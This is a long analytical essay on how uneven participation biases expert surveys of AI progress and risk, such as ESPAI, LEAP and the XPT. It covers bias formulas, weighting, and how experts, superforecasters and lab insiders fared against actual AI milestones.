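Reputation could produce the same pattern. A researcher at an AI safety organisation may have colleagues and funders who admire a good forecasting record, whereas a professor of computer vision probably doesn't. Even if the two were equally interested in the future of AI, the safety researcher could have more reason to join.

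## How does uneven participation distort a group's forecast?

A group's forecast is skewed too high or too low when people's willingness to answer is related to what they would have said. If the researchers who decline would have given much the same numbers as those who answer, a low response rate only makes the forecast less precise.

A short formula gives the size of the error. The statistician Jelke Bethlehem published it in 1988, and Jabkowski, Kohler and Kołczyńska (2025), in *Against All Odds*, restate it:

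bias of the respondents' mean = Cov(response probability, forecast) ÷ average response probability

The response probability is the chance that a person answers an invitation. Cov, short for covariance, measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. It is positive if people with higher forecasts are more likely to answer, negative if they are less likely to, and zero if forecasts and response probabilities are unrelated.

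The formula follows from the expected sum of the answers and the expected number of answers. Someone who answers with probability ρ and forecasts y adds ρ × y to the sum and ρ to the number. The respondents' mean is therefore close to the average of ρ × y divided by the average of ρ. By the definition of covariance, the average of ρ × y equals the average of ρ times the average of y, plus Cov(ρ, y). Dividing by the average of ρ gives the true mean plus the bias.

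### When lab staff rarely answer

Suppose an organiser invites 1,000 experts to forecast when AI will reach some milestone. Of these, 200 work at frontier labs and expect the milestone in 5 years, and 4% of them respond. The other 800 expect it in 15 years, and 10% of them respond. If everyone answered, the mean forecast would be 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 13 years. But only 8 lab employees and 80 others answer, so the mean is (8 × 5 + 80 × 15) ÷ 88, or about 14.1 years.

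The formula gives the same error. The average response probability is 8.8%. Lab staff's response probability is 4.8 percentage points below that average and their forecasts are 8 years below the mean, so the product of the two differences is 0.048 × 8 = 0.384. Everyone else's response probability is 1.2 points above average and their forecasts are 2 years above the mean, so their product is 0.012 × 2 = 0.024. The covariance is the average of these products over all 1,000 people, 0.2 × 0.384 + 0.8 × 0.024 = 0.096. Dividing it by the average response probability, 0.088, gives an error of about 1.1 years.

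An organiser who sees only the response rate could easily make the distortion worse. The table shows what happens if different people become more willing to answer.

| Change | Overall response rate | Respondents' mean | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 14.1 years | 1.1 years |
| Both groups respond twice as often | 17.6% | 14.1 years | 1.1 years |
| Only the 800 others respond twice as often | 16.8% | 14.5 years | 1.5 years |
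| Only lab staff respond more, at 10% | 10.0% | 13.0 years | None |

Twelve more answers from lab staff would remove the bias, although the overall response rate would hardly change. Doubling everyone's response rate would leave the bias the same, and so would inviting more people. With 10,000 invitations and the same response rates, the organiser would have 880 forecasts and a more precise estimate, but it would be just as biased.

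Organisers often report medians, which uneven participation can distort less or more than means. In this example, the median is 15 years both for the 1,000 people invited and for the 88 who answered, so it is unbiased, but it does not reflect what lab staff think. When opinion is more evenly divided, the median can be much further off than the mean. If 510 of the 1,000 worked at labs, the true median would be 5 years. But only about 20 of them would answer, compared with 49 of the others, so the respondents' median would be 15.

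In a panel, uneven dropout can also create a false trend. If half of 100 panelists expect a milestone in 5 years and the other half expect it in 15, their mean forecast is 10 years. If 20 of those who expect it in 5 years leave, the mean rises to 11.25, although nobody has changed their mind. An organiser can avoid this mistake by comparing only people who answered both times. Murphy and colleagues plan to repeat some LEAP questions from the second year on and to look at changes in individual forecasts as well as in the aggregate.

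### How well response rates predict bias

The response rate is a poor guide to bias in practice too. In 2008, Groves and Peytcheva compiled the results of 59 studies that had measured nonresponse bias. They found very little correlation between the nonresponse rate and the bias, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science.

Part of the reason is that a survey has one response rate but a different covariance for every question. Lab staff might differ greatly from other experts on when AI will automate research, but not at all on how much electricity it will use. The same 88 respondents' answers would then be biased on the first question but not the second. Groves and Peytcheva drew attention to this variation within studies.

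Later work gives more reason to worry about low response rates. Brick and Tourangeau (2017) reanalyzed the same data in *Responsive Survey Designs for Reducing Nonresponse Bias* and found that bias also differs substantially between studies. They argue that raising the response rate can reduce a study's bias on average, even if not for every question. Jabkowski and colleagues cite a 2018 review of 69 papers that found more bias where response rates were lower.

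Jabkowski and colleagues found that response rates fell across 776 European surveys conducted from 1999 to 2020, but bias did not grow. However, they measured bias through respondents' sex, because they could check this for many surveys without outside data. A sample can include the right share of women and still have too many optimists. The surveys also used carefully drawn samples of general populations, whereas a panel of AI experts starts from lists that the organisers compile.

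The largest possible bias grows with the share of people who don't answer, so ESPAI's 15% response rate and LEAP's 8% leave more room for error than higher rates would. But they are not evidence that the results are wrong. To find out how large the actual bias is, organisers need some information about the people who declined.

### What weighting can repair

If organisers know that lab staff are 20% of the people they invited, they can give lab staff's answers 20% of the weight. In the example, lab staff are 8 of 88 respondents, or 9%, so each of them counts as 2.2 people and each of the others as 0.88. The weighted mean is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 13 years, which is the correct figure.

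Weighting works here because the 8 lab employees who answered have the same forecast as the 192 who didn't. If the 8 expected the milestone in 9 years while their colleagues expected it in 5, the weighted mean would be 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 15 = 13.8 years. The true mean would still be about 13 and the unweighted mean about 14.5, so weighting would remove a little less than half of the error.

Confidentiality could easily produce such a difference at a frontier lab. If an engineer who has seen an unreleased model do well declines to take part, and a colleague who hasn't seen it accepts, giving lab staff's forecasts more weight increases the influence of the colleague who knows less.

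Weighting also makes the result depend more on a few people. Each of the 8 lab employees now has 2.5% of the total weight, compared with 1% for each other respondent. If one of them answered 45 years instead of 5, the weighted mean would rise by one year. By a standard approximation, the 88 weighted answers are about as precise as 77 unweighted ones.

To match a sample to its target on several traits, survey organisers usually use raking. They adjust the weights to match on one trait, then on the next, which slightly disturbs the first match, and repeat the cycle until the weights stabilise. LEAP's figures can illustrate the first round for two traits. People with ties to EA were 28% of respondents but 14% of those invited, so each gets a weight of 0.5 and everyone else gets about 1.19. Staff of the top AI labs were 8% of respondents but 18% of those invited, so their weights are then multiplied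 by 2.25 and everyone else's by about 0.89.

After that round, a lab employee with no ties to EA has a weight of about 2.7, six times the weight of about 0.45 for someone with ties to EA who works elsewhere. The final weights in LEAP are different because they also account for other traits.

### LEAP before and after weighting

Murphy and colleagues raked their expert sample on age, years of relevant experience, gender, continent, education, ties to EA and employment at a top lab, while keeping the four professional groups at equal weight. The table compares the people they originally planned to invite with those who answered the first wave.

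| Trait | Target | Before weighting | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties to EA | 14% | 28% | 12% |
| Works at a top AI lab | 18% | 8% | 16% |
| Average age | 40 | 37 | 40 |
| Lives in North America | 60% | 67% | 62% |
| Has a postgraduate degree | 75% | 77% | 79% |

The weighted sample matches the target well but not exactly. It has slightly too few people with ties to EA, and it is further from the target on education than the unweighted sample was.

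The weights changed the forecasts very little. For each forecast, Murphy and colleagues divided the difference between the weighted and unweighted medians by the standard deviation of the experts' answers, a measure of their spread. The typical difference was zero in all three waves. The largest differences were a fall of 0.38 standard deviations and a rise of 0.28. If the standard deviation on a question were 20 percentage points, a fall of 0.38 would lower the median by almost 8 points. That would matter to someone interested in that question, but large shifts were rare.

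This is good evidence that LEAP's main results do not depend on the large number of panelists with ties to EA. If those panelists had forecast very differently from the rest, halving their influence would have moved more of the medians. The evidence covers only the first three waves, which were mostly about AI's capabilities, its use in science and its adoption. Panelists with ties to EA could agree with the rest on topics like driverless taxis but disagree on others, such as human extinction.

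The result for lab staff is harder to interpret. Murphy and colleagues compared the four professional groups in pairs across many forecasts, and only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference. About 5% would do so by chance. The groups are small, so the comparisons could have missed moderate differences, but the panel's industry experts and economists clearly don't have radically different outlooks.

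People who work in industry may expect much the same future as other experts, or the few who join a forecasting panel may think more like academics than their colleagues do. The leaders of frontier labs expect much faster progress than the median panelist, which fits the second explanation but also fits the view that these leaders are unusually optimistic. Weighting can't show which explanation is right, because it uses only the forecasts of people who took part.

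Organisers can weight responses only by traits they know for both the respondents and everyone on their list. They can look up someone's employer or citations, but not whether she enjoys forecasting, trusts the funders or has seen a secret test result. Weighting also can't make up for people missing from the list. LEAP's target is the institute's own list of invitees, so weighting gives no share to a lab whose staff the institute couldn't find.

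### How wrong could the answer be?

A survey with a low response rate reveals very little about the whole group unless we make assumptions about the people who declined. If 15% of researchers answer and half of them give at least a 5% chance to an AI catastrophe, those respondents make up 7.5% of everyone invited. The true share could be anywhere from 7.5%, if none of the other 85% would have given such a high number, to 92.5%, if all of them would have.

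A larger survey with the same 15% response rate would not narrow this range, even if it covered a million researchers. Weighting the responses doesn't narrow it either, unless one assumes that respondents resemble nonrespondents with the same measured traits.

The true share is very unlikely to be near either limit, because that would require almost everyone who declined to hold the same view. It is more useful to ask how much response rates would have to differ between people with different views for a conclusion to fail. Grace and colleagues report that 57.8% of respondents to the 2023 ESPAI gave at least a 5% chance to "extremely bad" long-run outcomes of advanced AI, with human extinction as the example. Given an overall response rate of 15%, the next table shows the response rates that would have produced that figure if the true share among everyone invited had been lower.

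| True share who would give at least 5% | Their response rate | Everyone else's response rate |
|---|---|---|
| 57.8% | 15% | 15% |
| 50% | 17% | 13% |
| 25% | 35% | 8% |
| 10% | 87% | 7% |

If AI researchers were evenly split on whether the risk is at least 5%, response rates of 17% among those who think it is and 13% among the rest would produce the majority that ESPAI found. That is a modest difference, since researchers with ties to EA joined LEAP at twice the average rate. But if only one researcher in ten saw a risk that high, 87% of them would have had to respond, and almost no survey of busy professionals gets a response rate like that. ESPAI is therefore strong evidence that a large share of AI researchers see at least a 5% risk, but much weaker evidence that more than half do.

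### Do worried researchers inflate ESPAI's risk figures?

Critics of ESPAI argue that researchers who worry about AI are more likely to answer, and that this explains its well-known risk figures. In 2023, the median respondent put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 5%. Grace and colleagues also asked each person one of three questions about AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 5% for both the basic question and the same question limited to the next 100 years, and 10% for the one about humans losing control of AI systems.

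The critics' argument has some precedent. According to Murphy and colleagues, Müller and Bostrom found in a survey published in 2014 that specialists in the theory of AI answered more often than other experts and also worried more about the harm AI might do. In the formula, this is a positive covariance between responding and concern.

AI Impacts gives three main replies to the concern that worried people were overrepresented, each addressing a different way this could happen. The invitation did not mention risk, 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same 5% median as everyone else.

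The completion rate is the strongest reply to the narrow objection that unconcerned researchers left in disgust when they reached the questions about extinction. If they had, many more people would have stopped partway. AI Impacts also works through an extreme case in which the 5% who dropped out were the least worried 5%, and the least worried 5% of those who remained skipped the second question about extinction. The true medians would then be at the 47.5th and 45th percentiles of the recorded answers. Both medians would still be 5%, because so many people gave that number.

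That calculation leaves out the roughly 500 people who looked at the questions and answered none. If all of them would have given less than 5%, counting them would lower the share giving at least 5% from 57.8% to 49%. It is very unlikely that all of them would have answered that way. Extinction came up only on the third page, the last one people could see before they had to answer a question, so many of them had probably left before they saw it.

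The vague invitation addresses self-selection at an earlier stage, when people decide whether to open the survey. Most recipients would not have known that it included questions about extinction. Some could have guessed, because the emails linked to previous surveys and named some of the organisers. AI Impacts points out that the linked pages did not emphasise extinction, and that the median was also 5% in the 2016 survey, when the organisations behind it were much less well known. It also got similar answers in 2023 after extending the survey from two publication venues to six, which added many people who had never been invited before.

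These comparisons make it unlikely that fame or familiarity explains the result, but they can't rule out a bias that stayed about the same from survey to survey. If worried researchers were somewhat more willing to answer in 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median would be stable and too high every time.

The third reply uses a question about how much people had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. AI Impacts looked only at those who answered "very little" or "a little", meaning the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median was 5%. They had hardly thought about the subject, so concern about extinction is unlikely to have persuaded them to spend 15 minutes on a survey.

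This makes it implausible that a committed minority produced the 5% figure. By a rough calculation, even if all of the 10.3% of respondents who had given the subject "a great deal" of thought answered 5% or higher, 53% of the other respondents did too.

The comparison is less helpful for judging who is missing. Respondents who had thought little about AI risk may differ from nonrespondents who had thought equally little. Someone who finds speculation about the future interesting may be more willing to answer, and also more ready to give an unusual outcome a 5% chance. The comparison also leaves out people who have thought about the risk at length and consider it nonsense. They would have said they had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal", but some may refuse to take part because they don't want to support such research.

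Suppose that opinions explain 10% of refusals, as AI Impacts' 12 opt-out answers loosely suggested. Those people would make up 8.5% of everyone invited. If all of them would have given less than 5%, and the other nonrespondents resembled the respondents, the share giving 5% or more would fall from 57.8% to 53%. Also removing the 10.3% who had thought most about the subject would lower it to about 48%. Both assumptions are deliberately extreme, and together they only just turn the majority into a minority.

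Respondents who had thought more about the subject gave higher numbers. On the questions about extinction, Grace and colleagues report a median of 9% among people who had given the subject "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought. If such people also answer more often, they would raise the overall figures somewhat. It is unclear whether this would be a distortion, because thinking about the risk may have made them more worried, or they may have thought about it because they were already worried.

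Some of the measured differences in participation would push the results the other way. Researchers from Asia responded 84% as often as average, and those who had studied there as undergraduates gave a median extinction risk of 10%, compared with 5% for North Americans and Europeans. They also expected machines to outperform humans at every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did. If people from Asia were 40% of those invited, they would be about 34% of respondents, and the average date would be roughly eight months too late. AI Impacts concludes that without this bias, survey results would show AI as nearer and riskier.

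The shortage of company researchers made little difference to the median forecast, which was 5% in both industry and academia. Women expected fewer extreme outcomes of either kind, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. The measured traits therefore give little support to the claim that uneven participation inflates the risk figures. Any large bias would have to come from differences in opinion between people with similar measured traits.

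The mean is more sensitive than the median to uneven participation. On ESPAI's basic question about extinction, the median answer was 5% but the mean was 16%, because a minority gave very high numbers. A mean of 16% would also result if 10% of respondents answered 70% and the rest answered 10%. If the people answering 70% had responded at twice the rate of the others, they would make up only about 5% of everyone invited, and the mean across everyone invited would be about 13%. The median would be 10% in both cases. Anyone who cites ESPAI's mean therefore relies more heavily than someone citing its median on the assumption that the most worried researchers were no more likely than others to take part.

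### Volunteers who know the subject

The XPT's experts knew the tournament's subject when they volunteered. The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

Self-selection could create a gap of this size on its own. Imagine that 10,000 researchers hear about a tournament on extinction. 500 of them put the risk from AI at 10%, and 2% of this group volunteer. The other 9,500 put the risk at 0.5%, and 0.05% of them volunteer. The tournament would get 10 worried experts and about 5 unworried ones. The median forecast would be 10%, although 95% of the researchers would have said 0.5%.

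Nobody can calculate the bias in the XPT's forecasts, because the tournament had no fixed list of invitees from which to get response rates for the formula or targets for weighting. Its experts' strong ties to EA make it plausible that the bias raised the estimates.

ESPAI partly tests whether self-selection explains why the XPT's experts were more worried than the superforecasters. Its invitation did not mention risk and its respondents had published at major AI venues, yet their median for the next 100 years was 5%. ESPAI's question also covers permanent disempowerment, which should raise the answers. Still, if self-selection were the main reason for the gap, this broader group of AI researchers would likely have been much closer to the superforecasters' 0.38%. Much of the gap therefore probably reflects a real difference between the two kinds of forecaster.

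The superforecasters aren't a neutral baseline either. People who do well on geopolitical questions, where dramatic change within a year or two is rare, may be sceptical of dramatic change in general. That scepticism could be good judgment or a habit that fails for AI, and we can't tell which from the difference in medians.

### Recruiting people for their opinions

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited people because they disagreed, for what it called an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they differ. Nine superforecasters and two specialists formed a group that was sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The other group was made up of 11 specialists concerned about the risk. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other people in the effective altruism community had referred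 these concerned specialists.

The two groups read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants did not attribute even these changes to the arguments they had heard.

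The organisers chose people from the two ends of the range of opinion, so the gap between the groups does not measure how far apart AI experts are in general. If discussion brought people to roughly the same answer, an organiser could start with an unbalanced group and let the participants correct one another. But these groups remained far apart after weeks of serious work, so a mixed group's forecast would have depended mainly on whom the organisers invited.

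Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute found deeper differences in outlook. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. If people's views depend on their peers, recruiting through personal referrals is likely to bring in people who agree with one another.

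The mix of sceptics and concerned experts also mattered much more for some questions than for others. The table below assigns each person their group's median forecast, then compares the mean for the actual 22 participants with the mean for an imaginary panel of 18 sceptics and 4 concerned experts.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned | Mean of 11 and 11 | Mean of 18 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 10% | 4% |
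| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 35% | 32% |
| AI that exceeds humans at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% | 89% | 90% |

The severe harms in the second row include extinction, a major fall in population and very low well-being. The two panels gave nearly the same forecast for the arrival of powerful AI, so an organiser who asked only about that could have used either one. For the risk of catastrophe by 2100, however, replacing seven concerned participants with seven sceptics would have more than halved the published number.

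## Would the missing experts have forecast AI progress better?

Some of the missing experts probably would have forecast better, mainly on short-term questions about their own companies' unreleased systems. There is little reason to think famous researchers in general would have. In other fields, prominent experts have forecast no better than their less prominent colleagues, and the AI experts who took part in forecasting projects expected much slower progress than occurred.

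### What a larger panel can't fix

Adding experts to a panel helps little if they make the same mistakes as the people already on it. Suppose each forecast equals the true answer plus a shared error, *b*, and an independent personal error with standard deviation *s*. Averaging *n* forecasts gives an expected squared error of b² + s²/n, so a larger *n* shrinks only the second term.

For example, a panel's forecasts of a test score might be 20 points too low on average, with a standard deviation of 25 points. The average of 250 such forecasts would typically miss by √(400 + 625/250), or about 20.1 points. Adding 50 experts with the same bias would still leave a typical miss of about 20.1 points.

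If the 50 newcomers' forecasts were 5 points too low, the combined forecast would miss by about 17.6 points, while the newcomers' own average would miss by about 6. Even well-informed experts may not improve a panel's overall forecast much, so an organiser who recruits them should also report their answers separately.

### Fame, citations and specialist knowledge

According to Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Philip Tetlock was first puzzled in the 1980s by how often highly respected analysts of the cold war disagreed fundamentally about how it was going and what would happen next. He went on to collect tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts for *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts who were best known and most in demand with the media tended to be less accurate than their more obscure colleagues. Specialists did no better in their own subjects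 than experts from other fields.

Fame may not have made these experts worse forecasters. Tetlock found that people who explained events with one big idea forecast less accurately than people who drew on many. Broadcasters may prefer confident guests with simple stories, but machine-learning researchers usually become prominent through their papers, so his result may apply better to television commentators on AI than to highly cited scientists.

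DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, tested whether more-cited experts make more accurate forecasts. They ran an experiment in which online workers pressed two keys in turn for ten minutes under different incentives, such as higher pay or a donation to charity. They then asked 208 academic experts to predict how hard people had worked under 15 of these incentives. Accuracy was not correlated with citations, academic rank or field. The average of the experts' forecasts was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts.

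The study shows that eminence is a poor guide to accuracy when nobody has inside information, which is fairly direct evidence against recruiting people for their citation counts. But none of the experts in the study had seen the results in advance, while a researcher at a frontier lab may already have seen the answer to a question about AI.

Knowledge of the exact subject may be more useful. The Forecasting Collaborative, a group of scientists who test their own predictions, ran two tournaments on social trends in the United States, reported in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023). In the first, 86 teams received 39 months of data on up to 12 measures, including life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias. They forecast their chosen measures for each month from May 2020 to April 2021. A sample of 802 members of the public received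 the same data.

To compare errors on different scales, the organisers divided each team's average error by the average error of a simple method that predicts no change from one month to the next. If a measure had changed by an average of 2 points a month and a team missed by an average of 3, the team's score was 1.5. A score above 1 means the team did worse than the simple method had done on past data.

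In the first tournament, the social scientists were no more accurate than the public overall, though they did significantly better on four of the 12 measures. They beat all three of the organisers' simple statistical forecasts on only one measure. In the second tournament, which began six months later with 120 teams, they beat all three on five measures. Teams with scientific expertise in the subject they were forecasting were more accurate, as were teams that used simpler models and based their predictions on past data.

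The pandemic made this an unusually hard year to predict, and simple methods benefited because many trends barely moved. Luck may also have mattered a lot, since only one of the top teams in the first tournament was among the winners of the second. Still, the results suggest that organisers should look for people who know a question's particular subject. For a question about language models, an engineer who trains them may be more useful than a more famous professor who works on robot vision.

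### AI experts against superforecasters

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the XPT's first resolved questions, three years after participants had answered them. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, covers 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of those 38 were about AI's performance on tests. Three were about MATH (contest problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

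| Outcome | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave every one of these outcomes at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did. They were still surprised, especially by the Olympiad result, which they had given about a 1 in 12 chance. If these participants were typical of AI experts, recruiting more of them would have improved the forecasts, but the forecasts still wouldn't have been good. The XPT's experts may have included few people who build AI systems, though, so the table is weak evidence of how frontier-lab staff would have done.

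In *AI forecasting two years in*, an AI researcher who had commissioned earlier forecasts of performance on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks recalls that the forecasters badly underestimated progress in the first year, as did he and the experts he talked to. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that not everyone close to the research could foresee the progress.

Across all 38 questions, experts answering in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters, so the experts' advantage on AI did not extend to the tournament as a whole. On green technology, for instance, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts' prediction for the amount of carbon dioxide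 captured from the air was almost twice the superforecasters', and both were more than 30 times too high.

One explanation is that experts tend to be optimistic about the technologies they work on. AI happened to beat expectations, while green technology fell short. The experts on the two subjects were not necessarily the same people, and a few questions can't establish a general rule. But if optimism about their own fields explains both results, the AI experts' better forecasts are weak evidence that they understood AI better.

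An organiser would have done better with a simple calculation than with most individual participants' forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters did not beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median may have slightly outperformed the no-change rule, but it did not outperform the trend rule.

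The no-change rule did well partly because many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen. It would have done badly on AI benchmarks, where scores were rising quickly. An organiser might still gain more from a good chart of past progress than from two more weeks of recruiting, and could show the chart to everyone already on the panel.

### LEAP's forecasts and what happened

LEAP's experts are more prominent than the XPT's, and they answered three years later, when the speed of AI progress was much clearer. Their median forecasts were still too low on several important questions.

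| Question | When LEAP asked | Median expert forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 2025 | 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | August to September 2025 | 60% chance by 2040 | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 |
| Best score on hard LiveCodeBench Pro programming problems | November to December 2025 | 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% soon after the survey closed |

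LEAP's FrontierMath question covered the benchmark's first three tiers, whose problems might take a doctoral student several days. Murphy and colleagues report that only 23% of experts had a central forecast of 90% or more for 2030. Todd, who answered the question as a panel member, reports scores of 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% nine months later. His own forecast for the end of 2026 had been 32%, higher than most.

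At the time, 75% by 2030 did not look especially cautious. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, ran GPT-5 on the problems 32 times. The share that GPT-5 had solved at least once seemed to be levelling off below 50%. All the models together had solved 57% at least once, and Epoch AI guessed that even repeated attempts by all of them would stay below 70%. This estimate covered only existing models, but the people who knew the test best had good evidence that AI was still some way from mastering it.

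Forecasts on the programming question proved wrong even sooner. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, matching the median expert's forecast for five years later. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. These percentages come from small sets of problems. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of 15 problems, so one more or one fewer would change its score by almost seven points. Even with that margin of error, the forecast of 14% for 2026 was much too low.

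### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with the company's model Claude, as Yates (2026) describes in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step.

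The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent programs had checked it. Two tools also confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis.

LEAP's question might take longer to settle if the institute waits for the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes. *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (科学网, 2026) reports that Clay still listed the problem as unsolved and requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and wide acceptance before it considers a prize. That would delay a decision until at least late 2028, still well before 2040.

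A yes overstates how well the experts anticipated the proof, even though it makes their median forecast of 60% look fairly good. The question gave AI until 2040, and the proof came 14 months after the survey closed. If the chance had been the same each year, 60% by the end of 2040 would imply only about 7% by November 2026. Most experts probably thought a solution was more likely in the 2030s than in the first year, so the implied figure would be even lower.

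Other AI researchers expected an even longer wait. Todd reports that the median respondent to the 2024 ESPAI thought AI would not solve a problem of this kind until about 2054. LEAP's experts were closer to the truth, but this may not be a reason to recruit more prominent people, because either of two other differences could explain their earlier forecast. They answered about nine months later, after AI had reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, and their question also counted substantial help with a solution.

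Todd himself had estimated a 7% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by December 2027. He says few people expected the recent progress in mathematics, but Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, did in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI companies, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt and Marcus are both famous, so an organiser who recruited by fame could easily have picked either.

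### How forecasters reacted to faster progress

By spring 2026, LEAP's participants had raised their expectations. In LEAP's first wave, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The institute repeated the question nine months later, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of people who took part both times.

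| Group | Average level, first wave | Average level, eighth wave | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, and the gap between the two groups fell by half. On some questions, superforecasters now expected faster progress than the experts did. Their median forecast was that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. They also expected the panel to agree slightly sooner that artificial general intelligence exists, in 2047 instead of 2050.

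This weakens the case for adding many more AI specialists to a panel. Superforecasters seem to have started with lower expectations than the experts but responded more to new evidence. They may overreact, and nobody can yet score forecasts for 2040. But if they keep adjusting as they have, the experts' early advantage on AI may prove temporary.

Asking questions frequently can therefore correct some of the errors that better recruitment is supposed to prevent. But updates may come too late to be useful. Before the survey's eighth wave closed, a model had almost reached the level forecast for software tasks at the end of 2026. A government relying on that forecast in June would have been preparing for roughly what AI could already do.

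### The case that lab insiders knew more

People at frontier labs sometimes know a result weeks or months before the public, and one such result can matter a lot to a forecast. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, far above earlier models. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that this score already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among survey respondents who answered before the announcement. Those who answered afterward gave much higher forecasts.

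The change in forecasts was so large that the announcement probably caused most of it, though people who answered before and after may have differed in other ways. The higher forecasts seem to have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that the median forecast was about right for FrontierMath and for RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks. OpenAI employees who knew the score before the announcement could therefore have made better forecasts when almost nobody else could.

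An insider's advantage can also disappear quickly. Once OpenAI published the score, anyone could use it. An employee who knew about one unreleased model would have had a large advantage on a question about the next three months and a much smaller one on a question about 2030. Similarly, Alpöge's colleagues might have known about his proof before 20 November, but nobody at Anthropic could have known about it in September 2025, when LEAP asked about the Millennium problems.

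Insiders may also know better where the research is heading. They can see which methods are still improving with more computing power, how much their company plans to spend, and which apparent obstacles their colleagues have already overcome. This knowledge would stay useful for longer than a single test result, although it is harder to distinguish from enthusiasm.

Company leaders' forecasts offer some support for the idea that the missing experts would have done better. Todd's review found these forecasts only slightly too optimistic. He suggests, as a rule of thumb, that what the leaders said would take six months took six to 18. Superforecasters, by contrast, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

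### The case that they were just more optimistic

Murphy and colleagues found that the forecasts of LEAP's industry experts differed little from those of its other groups, even though lab leaders were publicly predicting human-level AI by 2026 to 2029. One would expect a larger difference if lab employees knew much more than other experts.

This result is weaker than it looks. Only 20 of the panel's 76 industry experts work at the leading companies, so a comparison between industry and academia could easily miss what those 20 know. Suppose they know that a test score will be 30 points higher than everyone else expects. Their forecasts would raise the industry average by about 8 points but might hardly change the median. If half of them skipped the question to protect confidential information, the average would rise by less than 5 points.

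Leaders' predictions are also poor evidence of what their employees would say privately. A chief executive who publicly predicts fast progress makes the company more attractive to investors and recruits. Employees who own shares have some of the same incentive, but an anonymous forecast would not affect the share price. Their private forecasts might therefore be more cautious than their leaders' public statements.

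The people who became leaders were also probably optimistic about AI progress before they saw any secret results. Someone who thought in 2018 that AI would progress slowly had little reason to start a company that spent heavily on training large models. The leaders may have had good reasons for their optimism, such as a correct theory that larger models would keep improving, or they may have been lucky.

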